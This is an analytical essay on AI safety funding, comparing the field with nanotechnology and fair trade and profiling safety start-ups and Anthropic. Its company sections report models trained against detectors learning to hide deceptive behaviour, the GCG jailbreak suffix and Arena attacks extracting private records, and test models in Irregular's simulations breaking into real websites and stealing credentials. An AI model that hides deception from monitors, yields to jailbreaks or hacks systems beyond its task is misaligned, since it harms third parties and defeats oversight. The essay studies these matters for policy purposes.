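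Governments have changed how they use the term "AI safety". Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023. France hosted a successor in February 2025, but dropped "safety" from the title and made it one of five themes. The American vice-president, JD Vance, began his speech there by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. That year, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

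None of this shows that commercial projects caused the change. France wanted to promote its AI industry, and Vance wanted to talk about AI's opportunities. The old work also continued under the new names. The AI Security Institute later created the Alignment Project, and Transformer describes Paul Christiano as head of safety at the American centre.

Companies also influence what the public hears about safety research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. Researchers sometimes avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and come from a single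 company, but if they are typical, outsiders see a selection of research that makes AI look safer than it is.

Recruitment has not suffered so far. Academics used to treat existential safety as a fringe concern. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion, but she now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. A broader meaning of "safety" may have helped, because a student can join without accepting that AI might cause extinction. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these recruits go on to work on existential safety.

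The effects on policy are still only predictions. A legislator who thinks "AI safety" means product security might require companies to check that chatbots don't leak customers' data, and then consider the problem solved. Companies would hire people to run the checks, universities would train more of them, and a professional body representing them would advise on the next law. The backlash Christiano feared could lead other legislators to oppose anything that carries the label. But Casper could be right that ordinary product rules will create institutions able to block a dangerous system later. That would be more likely if the rules let a regulator inspect models and delay their release than if they only required companies to pass a fixed list of tests.

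## Nanotechnology and fair trade as precedents

Nanotechnology and the fair trade movement both went through something like what critics fear for AI safety. A few enthusiasts made nanotechnology famous, but most of the money then went to established researchers doing different work under the same name. After fair trade campaigners got their goods into supermarkets, large companies pressed them to lower their standards.

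### Drexler's idea and the government's money

In 1981 Eric Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a paper arguing that scientists could design proteins to work as tiny machines, and that these could build better ones. His popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described "assemblers" that could make almost anything by bonding atoms in a chosen pattern. He later worked out a more detailed version, called molecular manufacturing, in which a desktop factory would guide reactive molecules into position and join them into larger and larger parts.

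Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists some of his calculations. The machinery would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (just under three hours) and could double its own production capacity in the same time. At that rate, one factory could become about 400 in a day with enough materials and energy. This helps explain both the excitement about cheap goods and the fear of "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the Earth's resources.

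In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian McCray (2005) credits Drexler and his allies with bringing nanotechnology to the attention of policymakers. Many scientists were hostile, and one called it "nanoreligion". Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted to drop the exaggerated claims and win support for a more conventional research programme. In March 1999 he proposed one to the White House, with a first-year budget of about $500 million. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and said that some of the goals might take 20 years or more.

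Clinton asked for $495 million for the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Congress gave $422 million according to Lane and Kalil's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005), or $465 million according to McCray. Lane and Kalil had promoted the plan from inside the White House. By 2006 the annual budget had reached an estimated $1.3 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* requested a record $2.2 billion and put the total since 2001 at over $45 billion, including that request. The *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* lowered the request to $1.45 billion.

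Some of this money paid for existing chemistry, physics and materials research. Agencies were spending $270 million a year on nanoscale research before the initiative began, so the first budget added less than $200 million. The official definition covered work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across, and Lane and Kalil acknowledge that much of chemistry and physics deals with things of that size. They say the initiative was never meant to fund all of it, only work on the new properties that materials gain at that scale. But the initiative makes no grants. *A Matter of Size* (2006), an official review by the National Research Council, describes it as a way of coordinating what agencies fund. An agency could therefore raise its nanotechnology total by counting projects it would have paid for anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth came from relabelling.

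The initiative's supporters openly wanted it to help older fields. One of Lane and Kalil's arguments for it was that it would revitalise the physical sciences and engineering, whose budgets had stagnated in the 1990s.

Relabelling can also inflate the results. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*, estimates that products that rely on nanotechnology to be competitive earned about $3 trillion worldwide in 2020. About $350 billion of this came from computer chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres. Chipmakers had been shrinking those features for decades and had strong commercial reasons to continue, so they would probably have earned most of that $350 billion without the initiative.

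### The break with Drexler

Legislators funded the initiative for different reasons. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis argued that they wanted Drexler's revolution, and quoted a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". But Senator Trent Lott praised the initiative because it might bring research facilities to states like his own, Mississippi. So at most part of the budget was money that might otherwise have gone to Drexler's programme.

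Researchers also had a reason to avoid associating with Drexler. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in the magazine *Wired* that self-replicating machines might threaten humanity and called for a halt to research. Drexler later accused the initiative's leaders of neglecting molecular manufacturing because public fear of it might endanger their funding.

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had urged Congress to fund the initiative. Smalley argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to arrange individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers and would bring reactive molecules together, somewhat as enzymes do. *Chemical and Engineering News* published their exchange on 1 December 2003. *The New Atlantis*, which sympathised with Drexler, described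 the two men as talking past each other and said Smalley had abandoned scientific argument by the end, when he accused Drexler of scaring children.

Two days later President Bush signed an act authorising another $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill would have required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes into crystals. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented nanotechnology companies, admitted to a reporter that the alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The New Atlantis complained that the new wording made the study useless, since scientists had already achieved self-assembly.

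The National Research Council committee that carried out the study looked at the larger question anyway. It agreed that self-assembly worked, but explained why it would not be enough for very complex products. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, a product with 1,000 parts will come out right about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's factories would need far more control than simple self-assembly provides.

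The committee found that his calculations used accepted science. But many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory, and the committee thought it impossible to predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories could be. It placed his work in a tradition that includes Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and modern studies of space elevators. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments linked to the theory.

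Around the end of 2009, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the experiments the committee wanted. The physicist Richard Jones replied that the initiative had no doubt paid for some work on triggering chemical reactions with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms, but that work had proved harder and less useful than people expected. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found a few small nonprofits working explicitly on molecular manufacturing, while related research, such as folding DNA into useful shapes, was thriving in universities. Drexler's programme received either nothing or very little, depending on how much of this related work one counts.

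### Capture or good judgement

Some of Drexler's supporters believe that chemists and materials scientists captured both the name and the money. Drexler himself complained that interest in fashionable topics had "diverted resources into short-term efforts", though he called those efforts "well worth doing". The change to the 2003 bill is probably the best evidence for his supporters' view, because an industry group tried to prevent an independent assessment of a rival idea. "Nanotechnology" also now usually refers to work that has little to do with Drexler's, and his idea goes by "atomically precise manufacturing". But he had no exclusive claim to the word, which McCray traces to a 1974 Japanese conference paper, where it meant very precise machining.

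The other view is that experts moved money from an unproven idea to productive science. Jones called the story of a hijacking "hugely misleading". He argued that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from living cells, because molecular machines in water work on quite different principles from the gears and factories of everyday engineering. He also estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the quarrel over Drexler was irrelevant elsewhere. If American chemists were the main obstacle, researchers in China, Japan or Europe would probably have taken up molecular manufacturing seriously. This comparison is imperfect, because Roco says that the American initiative partly inspired many foreign programmes, and they may have copied its priorities.

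Drexler's allies may also have harmed their own cause. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked for lessons for the young field of AI risk, which Open Philanthropy had begun to fund. He found that advocates of molecular nanotechnology sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of chemists, who then worked to exclude them. Some chemists also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much any of this mattered, and thought doubts about feasibility might fully explain the field's slow growth. His account was brief, and he wrongly wrote that Bush created the initiative in 2003.

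The two views are compatible, since chemists may have been protecting their budgets and also been right about the physics. Grant records would help show whether budgets or physics mattered more. They would suggest capture if reviewers rejected sound experiments on molecular manufacturing to avoid embarrassment, but not if reviewers found specific technical faults or hardly anyone applied. Comparing the same laboratories' grants before and after 2000 could also show whether their research changed or only its description.

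The experiments the National Research Council recommended would provide more direct evidence. Good judgement easily explains why most of the money went to chemistry, but it does not easily explain why almost none went to testing the idea that had excited some of the legislators. One per cent of the 2006 budget would have been $13 million. However, the committee also said that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, so the funders may have had nothing specific to fund.

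Even if there was capture, it is hard to say how much displacement it caused. Drexler's programme had no large federal grants in 2000, so it lost only the chance of a share in the new money. Nobody knows whether Congress would have voted for that money without the support of the established fields.

### How fair trade grew

The fair trade movement began in the 1940s and tries to get better prices and working conditions for poor producers in developing countries. Many of its founders also wanted broader change. A definition cited by Fichtl includes campaigning to change the rules of international trade. Equal Exchange's *Reflections from Rink on the “Fair Trade Experiment”*, an account by one of the movement's early traders, says the work always had "an underlying vision of structural change".

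For decades the fair trade movement mostly sold handicrafts in its own shops. In the 1990s and 2000s it turned to certification, in which an organisation checks that a product meets a standard and lets the seller display a label. Certified coffee and chocolate then spread to supermarkets and chains such as Starbucks. According to Faunalytics' *Learning From The Fair Trade Movement*, sales grew from just under $1 billion in 2004 to $11.63 billion in 2018, or about 19 per cent a year. That was still less than 1 per cent of international trade.

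Harris (2021) concludes in *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* that working with mainstream companies changed what people bought much faster than building separate supply chains would have. But it also led weaker certification schemes to proliferate and pressured existing ones to lower their standards. The certifier Fair Trade USA left the international labelling body and set up its own system.

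Competition between certifiers makes this pressure hard to resist. A company that dislikes one certifier's rules can threaten to switch to another, and a certifier that loses a supermarket chain loses income and influence. Shoppers are unlikely to notice the difference between two similar labels. Harris therefore advises movements to keep the number of competing schemes small, and warns that flexible standards are especially easy to erode. This warning is relevant to proposals for AI safety certification.

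A weaker standard can still do more good in total. Suppose a strict label earns farmers an extra 20 cents a pound on one million pounds of coffee, or $200,000. A supermarket chain then introduces a weaker label that earns them an extra 5 cents a pound, and everyone who bought the strict coffee switches to it. Farmers are better off if the weaker label sells ten million pounds, which earns them $500,000, but worse off if it sells only three million, which earns them $150,000.

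Doherty and Davies, who had more than 30 years' experience in the fair trade business between them, welcomed the growth of the market in *Where now for fair trade* (2012) but feared that going mainstream would damage fair trade's credibility as an ethical standard. The movement has also had effects beyond its sales. In *Fair Trade*, a history of the movement, van Dam says that it did much to make "corporate social responsibility" widely accepted and fuelled recent debates about making companies legally responsible for workers' rights. Critics of ethics washing may see both good and harm in the wide acceptance of corporate social responsibility.

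Harris, who has also applied this history to AI, considers it weak evidence for limiting AI companies' say in safety decisions. But overall, Harris guesses that the companies need to be involved and that shutting them out would be counterproductive.

### Where the comparisons hold

| | Nanotechnology | Fair trade | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Governments and companies | Shoppers | Philanthropists, investors, governments and AI companies |
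| Whether funders could measure quality | Yes for new materials, but not yet for molecular manufacturing | Mostly, because auditors can check prices and working conditions | Yes for products, but not for existential safety |
| Whether the original aim was feasible | Unknown | Yes for better prices; changing the rules of trade was much harder | Disputed |

Politicians who could not judge nanotechnology research relied on established scientists when funding it, which resembles what Wentworth feared for alignment. Most of the money for existential safety has so far come from donors who know the field, so the comparison would fit better if governments or inexperienced donors became the main funders. It also fits academic research better than start-ups, because the fields that gained from the nanotechnology initiative were old and prestigious. Their nearest equivalent is mainstream machine learning,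 not a new company selling a tool for monitoring agents.

Companies did put pressure on the fair trade movement's standards, but its customers were unusual. People who buy fair trade coffee pay extra to help strangers, much as donors do, and some will object if they learn that a label has become meaningless. A bank that buys a monitoring tool would have no reason to object to a meaningless "AI safety" label.

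Certifiers came under pressure to weaken fair trade standards even though auditors could check what farmers were paid. AI safety has no such check on claims about extinction, so its standards are probably easier to weaken. Small benefits to coffee farmers add up, but a safeguard that covers a thousand harmless AI systems and misses the one dangerous system may not reduce existential risk at all. Drexler's ideas were easier to test than claims about extinction, because researchers could test individual parts of a molecular factory in a laboratory without building the whole thing. In Wentworth's comparison with cancer research, drug companies can likewise run clinical trials.

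The biggest difference from nanotechnology is what follows if the original goal is impossible. If molecular manufacturing is impossible, the money that went to chemistry was well spent, and grey goo is not a threat. But if aligning a superintelligent system is impossible, the danger will remain for as long as companies keep trying to build one, and the money that went to more reliable chatbots will have done nothing to stop them.

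## What companies funded in the name of AI safety have done

Adept, Goodfire, Gray Swan and Irregular are start-ups that have presented their work as a way to make AI safer. Adept built software agents for office work, Goodfire studies what goes on inside AI models, Gray Swan protects models from attackers, and Irregular tests how well new models can hack. Anthropic is much bigger than any of them, and both critics and defenders of safety businesses cite it as evidence. This section covers what each company claimed, what it sells, who pays, how much it raised, and how its work affected safety.

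### Adept

Scholl did not name the start-up that offered the "safest path to general intelligence", but it was almost certainly Adept. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, quotes Adept's plan for a model "trained to use every software tool, API, and webapp that exists", which closely matches the plan Scholl described. In the same passage, Adept called its approach a "practical path".

AI Business counted nine founders of Adept, including David Luan, a research director at Google. Another was Ashish Vaswani, lead author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Vaswani told Fortune (2022) that he wanted machines to perform actions for people as well as talk to them, and that Adept's software would learn from human feedback. Greylock, an investor, liked the idea of products that people could use immediately but that "contain the seeds of generality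 for the future".

Human feedback was the main reason to think this path might be safer than others. But an office worker who corrects an agent teaches it to fill in a form properly. Her corrections reveal little about what a far more capable agent would do if it could stop people from correcting it.

Adept raised $65 million at its launch in 2022. The outline of a later interview with Luan, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, puts Adept's funding rounds at $420 million. The company planned to sell its agents to businesses. In June 2024 Amazon licensed Adept's technology and hired Luan and several other founders to work on Amazon's own general-purpose AI. Vaswani had already left to start another company.

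Nobody seems to have credited Adept with a safety method that other researchers now use. Larger companies sell agents that operate software, and they would very probably have built them without Adept, so Adept deserves little credit or blame for what those agents do. Its investors also probably didn't misunderstand what they were funding. They included the chief executive of Uber and the head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, who had obvious reasons to fund a promising software company whether or not it was the safest one. Adept is therefore a better example of a doubtful safety claim than of money diverted from work on existential safety.

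### Goodfire

Goodfire has a much stronger claim to be doing existential safety work, because it specialises in interpretability. When it announced its first $7 million of funding in 2024, it described itself as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit, and said that it aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". In the same announcement, it also appealed to ordinary businesses, citing a survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of a model's unintended behaviour.

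Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes the next round, which Anthropic joined. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling interpretability research "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. In February 2026 Goodfire announced another $150 million in funding, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

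Goodfire sells access to a platform for explaining and changing a model's behaviour and for monitoring the model in use. It also uses the platform to extract scientific knowledge from models. It names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners. Goodfire says it halved the rate at which a language model makes things up, and that it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying another company's model. Both results would be valuable, but neither addresses the risk of extinction.

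### The dispute over shaping training

The February announcement coincided with a Goodfire essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, that alarmed some safety researchers. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training update into parts that people can label, such as "mathematics" and "pirate slang", and let the model learn only the parts they want. Just deleting the slang part fails, because the model still learns the slang another way. Goodfire says other methods work for fairly simple behaviours. It imagines a second model eventually using a written constitution to decide what the first should learn from each example.

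Critics want to keep interpretability out of training and use it only to check the finished model, because a model trained with it may learn to hide the signs of bad behaviour and carry on behaving badly. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's founders on The Cognitive Revolution, traces this worry partly to OpenAI's work on "obfuscated reward hacking".

Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in a test, and a detector that reads its internal activity catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model to avoid setting off the detector, and in the next test the detector catches only five. The model may now give only five deceptive answers, or it may still give 100 and have learned to hide 95 of them. The detector's count is the same either way, so the developer needs another check that the training has not spoiled.

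Goodfire tried to avoid this problem when it trained a model to make up fewer answers. It ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not lower the detector's score just by changing its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that the method kept working through billions of tokens (fragments of text) of training, and that the detector could still find made-up answers in the trained model. It also suggests using faster interpretability tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for the final check. It admits that these tools share some assumptions, which limits the check's independence, and that any solution would need extensive testing before a frontier developer relied on it.

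Made-up answers are a convenient fault to start with, because researchers can look up the facts to check whether the detector still works. They have no comparable way to check whether a model is concealing its aims, so Goodfire's result is only modest evidence that its methods would be safe to use against deception.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this line of research. Developers already train models on imperfect signs of good behaviour, and a model's internals might reveal what its behaviour cannot, such as whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. The researcher also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final check on a trained model, but is more worried about developers who keep updating the detector during training, since that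 could teach a model to become unreadable to new detectors as well.

In the comments, Goodfire's business worried people more than its research did. One critic objected to Goodfire selling frontier companies help with these methods. Another expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to fix a problem, unless someone had already proved that it made models hide things. The author replied that there were only about five frontier companies to sell to, and that they could work out the methods themselves and would probably not pay more than $25 million. The first critic could not see how else investors expected Goodfire to earn over $1.2 billion. The author was somewhat puzzled too, but suggested scientific discoveries, or sales to the many companies that adapt freely available models.

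Goodfire's effect on existential risk may depend on which customers it finds. If a university laboratory discovered that its method was dangerous, it could publish the finding and work on something else. Goodfire could do the same, but this would be much harder if the method had become its main product.

### Goodfire's October result

Goodfire's best evidence of a contribution to safety is an essay of 15 October 2026, in which its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that AI models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. A model consists largely of neurons, small units that respond to particular features of its input, and many neurons had seemed to respond to unrelated things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects. While working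 at OpenAI in 2023, he interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

The essay also gives a figure of about 90 per cent for a newer model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns that 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable. He also thinks some of the excitement got out of hand, especially among people who do not work on interpretability. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, worries that understanding individual neurons will not give a complete picture. A harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with others.

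If Cammarata is right, the benefit could be large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how developers might use much better interpretability to monitor a model for deception while people are using it, though it warns that Cammarata may be wrong about the result or its implications. Because he published his argument, researchers elsewhere can test it without buying anything from Goodfire, which makes it much more useful to existential safety than a private improvement to one customer's model.

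### Gray Swan

Gray Swan sells protection against people who try to make AI systems misbehave. Its founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, helped show in 2023 that adding a string of apparently random characters to a request could make a chatbot ignore its rules. Ren and colleagues included this attack, called GCG, in their study of benchmarks.

Gray Swan also runs the Arena, a website where about 15,000 people compete to break AI models. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges in about a year and won $10,000. Some challenges required getting a model to reveal medical records or print the full lyrics of "Hotel California". Gray Swan uses the successful attacks to train its two main products, a program that attacks customers' systems to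 find weaknesses and another that blocks harmful requests and answers.

Gray Swan (2026) announced in May that it had raised $40 million, and Forbes puts its valuation at $200 million. It has more than 20 customers, and Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the developers that use it. Gray Swan says its work is cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's risks and safeguards.

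The system cards show that developers find the tests worth reporting. They would be better evidence of reduced risk if they also showed that a developer had delayed a release or changed a model because of Gray Swan's findings. There is still a reasonable case that the work matters. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that general progress will not stop jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that extracts song lyrics from a model today might extract instructions for a biological weapon from a later one.

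But Gray Swan openly promises to speed up deployment. In a press release about a new executive, Rob Jenks, it offered businesses a way to "innovate at full speed without compromising security". Jenks said he had seen too many companies stall their AI projects because they could not secure them. In the earlier formula, these claims imply a high *a*, the risk added by faster deployment. Gray Swan's customer list also suggests a high *q*, the chance that the market would do the work without donations, so a donor would probably change little by funding it, whatever its overall effect on risk.

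Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI, and OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer. Nothing suggests that this has influenced the tests, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a reassuring result from a tester with no connection to the company that built the model.

### Irregular

Irregular tests frontier models for developers before release. Sequoia Capital, an investor, says Irregular works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and measures how good their models are at cyberattacks. Developers can use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, and perhaps whether to release it. The work is relevant to existential safety if AI-enabled cyberattacks, or a model that can break out of its developer's systems, could lead to a catastrophe.

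In 2026 Irregular's tests caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent. *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a simulation of a dishonest employee trying to steal a company's data. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company without realising that it matched a real web address, and the models had internet access. The models nearly always attacked the simulated company, as instructed, but in a few runs they attacked the real site, stole login details and got into its database. One model went to another site with a similar name and found login details that someone had posted publicly.

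Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But a tester that runs enough simulations should expect some very rare failures. If each run has a chance *p* of going wrong, then

chance of at least one failure in *n* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 10 per cent in 1,000 runs and 63 per cent in 10,000. Irregular runs thousands of simulations or more before a typical release, usually within two or three days. It also says that monitoring software has trouble finding the few dangerous actions, because a log of a simulated cyberattack looks suspicious throughout.

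Irregular says that one of its customers first disclosed the problem on 30 July. That customer was Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in the following days, and Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* quotes Meta blaming a "misconfiguration". Google was last, confirming in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the main failure was in how the developers and their supplier managed the tests, and that people mistook this for four companies separately losing control of their models. OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, but that case differs because the agents found their own way onto the internet.

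Irregular disabled the test, notified the affected organisations and promised to publish a guide to safer testing. It also played down what the incident revealed about the models, arguing that the real site was poorly secured and most frontier models could have broken into it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that critics said Irregular had left key questions unanswered, and notes that the company did not say how many incidents there had been. Before Google came forward, The Record had asked whether any other clients were involved, and Irregular would not go into details. Omer Nevo, one of its founders, told CTech that "we still have a lot to improve".

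The Next Web (2026) called Irregular a "single point of failure" in the testing of frontier models. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* says the company has only about 35 employees and that OpenAI and Anthropic still work with it. Irregular is probably not a look-alike, because developers can learn something important about dangerous capabilities from its tests. But a test that is relevant to existential safety can still be inadequately contained, and a funder who asks only about relevance will miss that risk.

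### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They hoped that a company worried about catastrophe could study the most powerful models by building them, and influence competitors and governments as a leading developer. Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses, programmers and the public, and raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale.

Defenders give Anthropic credit for its interpretability research and for investing in Goodfire, which might compete with its own researchers. In 2023 it published a policy to match its safeguards to the dangers of its models, and other developers later adopted similar policies. Its donations to Public First Action support rules that would also bind Anthropic. It was the first of Irregular's customers to publicly disclose the breaches, though its own models had caused some of them.

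Critics reply that Anthropic has added another powerful competitor to a race it considers dangerous. They can also point to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and, Transformer reported, would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change looks like the result of much the same pressure that weakened fair trade standards.

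The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its position to less careful developers. That may be true, but competitors are most likely to be close behind when the race is most intense, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most. With this exception, the promise protects the public much less than the original seemed to.

Whether Anthropic has reduced existential risk depends on what would have happened without it. Its researchers might have built equally capable models at OpenAI or Google, with less emphasis on safety. Or having one fewer competitor might have given everyone more time. People's answers depend on how much they think competition has sped up progress, and on whether they expect Anthropic's research to work on much stronger systems. The company's growth isn't evidence for either answer, because it would look equally impressive in both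 cases.

Anthropic also complicates the argument about displacement. Unlike money spent on grants, the shares that Tallinn and Moskovitz bought early have become far more valuable and could fund many more grants. If its staff and founders also keep their pledges, Anthropic may bring existential safety much more money than it took from the field. Critics could accept this and still think that Anthropic's growth did more harm than the grants will do good.

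### The market and its donors

Gray Swan belongs to a wider market for enterprise AI security. Businesses buy tools to stop their AI systems from leaking data, obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, or exceeding their permissions. There seems to be no reliable figure for the market's size. Commercial forecasts depend heavily on whether they include ordinary security software with some added AI features.

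The sums that individual companies have raised are easier to check. Goodfire has raised $207 million over three rounds, Gray Swan has raised $40 million, and Irregular has raised $80 million from Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The total is $327 million, all of it since 2024, which is more than half of the $566 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. Adept raised more than these three companies combined.

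Nearly all of this money came from investors seeking profit. Wing Venture Capital backed both Goodfire and Gray Swan. The investment arms of Salesforce, Snowflake and Samsung also joined funding rounds, and their parent companies benefit when businesses feel safe using AI. So there is little reason to think these investors would otherwise have funded existential safety. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, is a less clear case. He invested in Goodfire and also funds AI safety research through his philanthropy, so he could have donated the money instead, though nothing shows that he considered it.

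Irregular did receive money from a safety philanthropist. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs* records a two-year grant of $6.8 million, made in February 2024 under Irregular's former name, for software and analysis to reduce the security risks of advanced technology. The grant equals about 2 per cent of the $327 million and came from the best-informed funder in the field, so it is poor evidence that look-alikes are diverting naive donors. It may even have been a good example of additionality, because Irregular was still new and had not yet raised most of its money from investors. The other start-ups named only investors in their announcements, although a company announcing a large investment has little reason to mention a small grant.

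Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, then left to become Goodfire's chief scientist. His move was a loss for existential safety only if his work at DeepMind would have been more useful, and Goodfire has let him continue in the same field. A researcher who left the same team to sell compliance software would be a much clearer loss.

### Why these cases are not a sample

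The companies on this list are well known because they raised a lot of money, caused controversy or made the news when something went wrong. A small company that quietly sold a useful safety tool would probably not be on it. Neither would one that took $300,000 from a worried donor, built a chatbot filter and closed a year later, although it would better illustrate what critics fear.

Even a random sample of four companies would prove little. If only 47 per cent of all such companies reduced existential risk, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance that all four did (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A proper study would start with every company that had asked safety donors for money over some period, including those that failed. Researchers would classify each company from its original application before learning how it turned out, because commercial success or a scandal could bias them. Nobody seems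 to have done this, so the table below compares five cases and does not estimate how common look-alikes are.

| Company | What it claimed | What it sells | Who pays | How much it raised | What followed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept | A safe, practical path to general intelligence | Agents that operate office software | Businesses | About $420 million | No known lasting contribution; several founders joined Amazon |
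| Goodfire | Understanding models will help to prevent catastrophe | Tools to explain, change and monitor models | Companies and research institutes | $207 million in three rounds | Promising published research; a dispute over its use in training |
| Gray Swan | Businesses and developers can use AI safely and securely | Simulated attacks, and filters that block real ones | Frontier developers and other businesses | $40 million in its latest round | Its tests appear in 11 system cards, by its own count; effect on releases unknown |
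| Irregular | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities before release | Simulated cyberattacks carried out by new models | Frontier developers | $80 million from investors and a $6.8 million grant | Useful tests, but poor containment let models enter real systems |
| Anthropic | A safety-minded company should be among the leading developers | Claude models | Businesses, programmers and the public | $81.3 billion in its 2026 share sale alone | Influential research and policies, but more competition and a weaker promise to pause |

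## The case for safety businesses

Some people who want to prevent extinction think that AI safety has too few businesses. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make the fullest case in *AI safety needs startups*, written for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field. They accept that markets are terrible at pricing safety and that unregulated companies leave society with the risks. They favour companies anyway, because they think research groups and charities lack the money, feedback and customers to make AI safer on a large scale. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an earlier essay from the consultancy AE Studio, argues that the field needs new approaches because most alignment researchers AE surveyed thought the field was not on track to succeed.

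Many of the advocates have a stake in the argument. Mawby is building an AI safety company, and AE offers to tell investors about start-ups it knows. They also have experience selling safety products, which most of their critics lack.

### A separate pool of money

Mawby and Landes put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, more than 300 times the $566 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety. One start-up, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in one round, three times what Longview Philanthropy gave all year. Eric Ho, who went on to co-found Goodfire, wrote in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that companies could draw on "a different pool of resources" and would not depend on donors' generosity. If investors would otherwise have backed another software company, a safety business takes no money from existential safety.

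Investors' money may also be more dependable. A nonprofit that loses its main funder may have no one else to turn to for money. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* gives the example of FTX's charitable fund, which granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed. A company can approach other investors if it has a strong business case.

Many existential safety projects will never have one. Flapping Airplanes is an AI research laboratory, so the $180 million it raised shows what investors will pay for progress in AI. Goodfire, Gray Swan and Irregular have together raised $327 million since 2024, less than 0.2 per cent of one year's AI venture capital. That share could grow. Ho guessed that companies would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, though much of that would go on faults in ordinary products.

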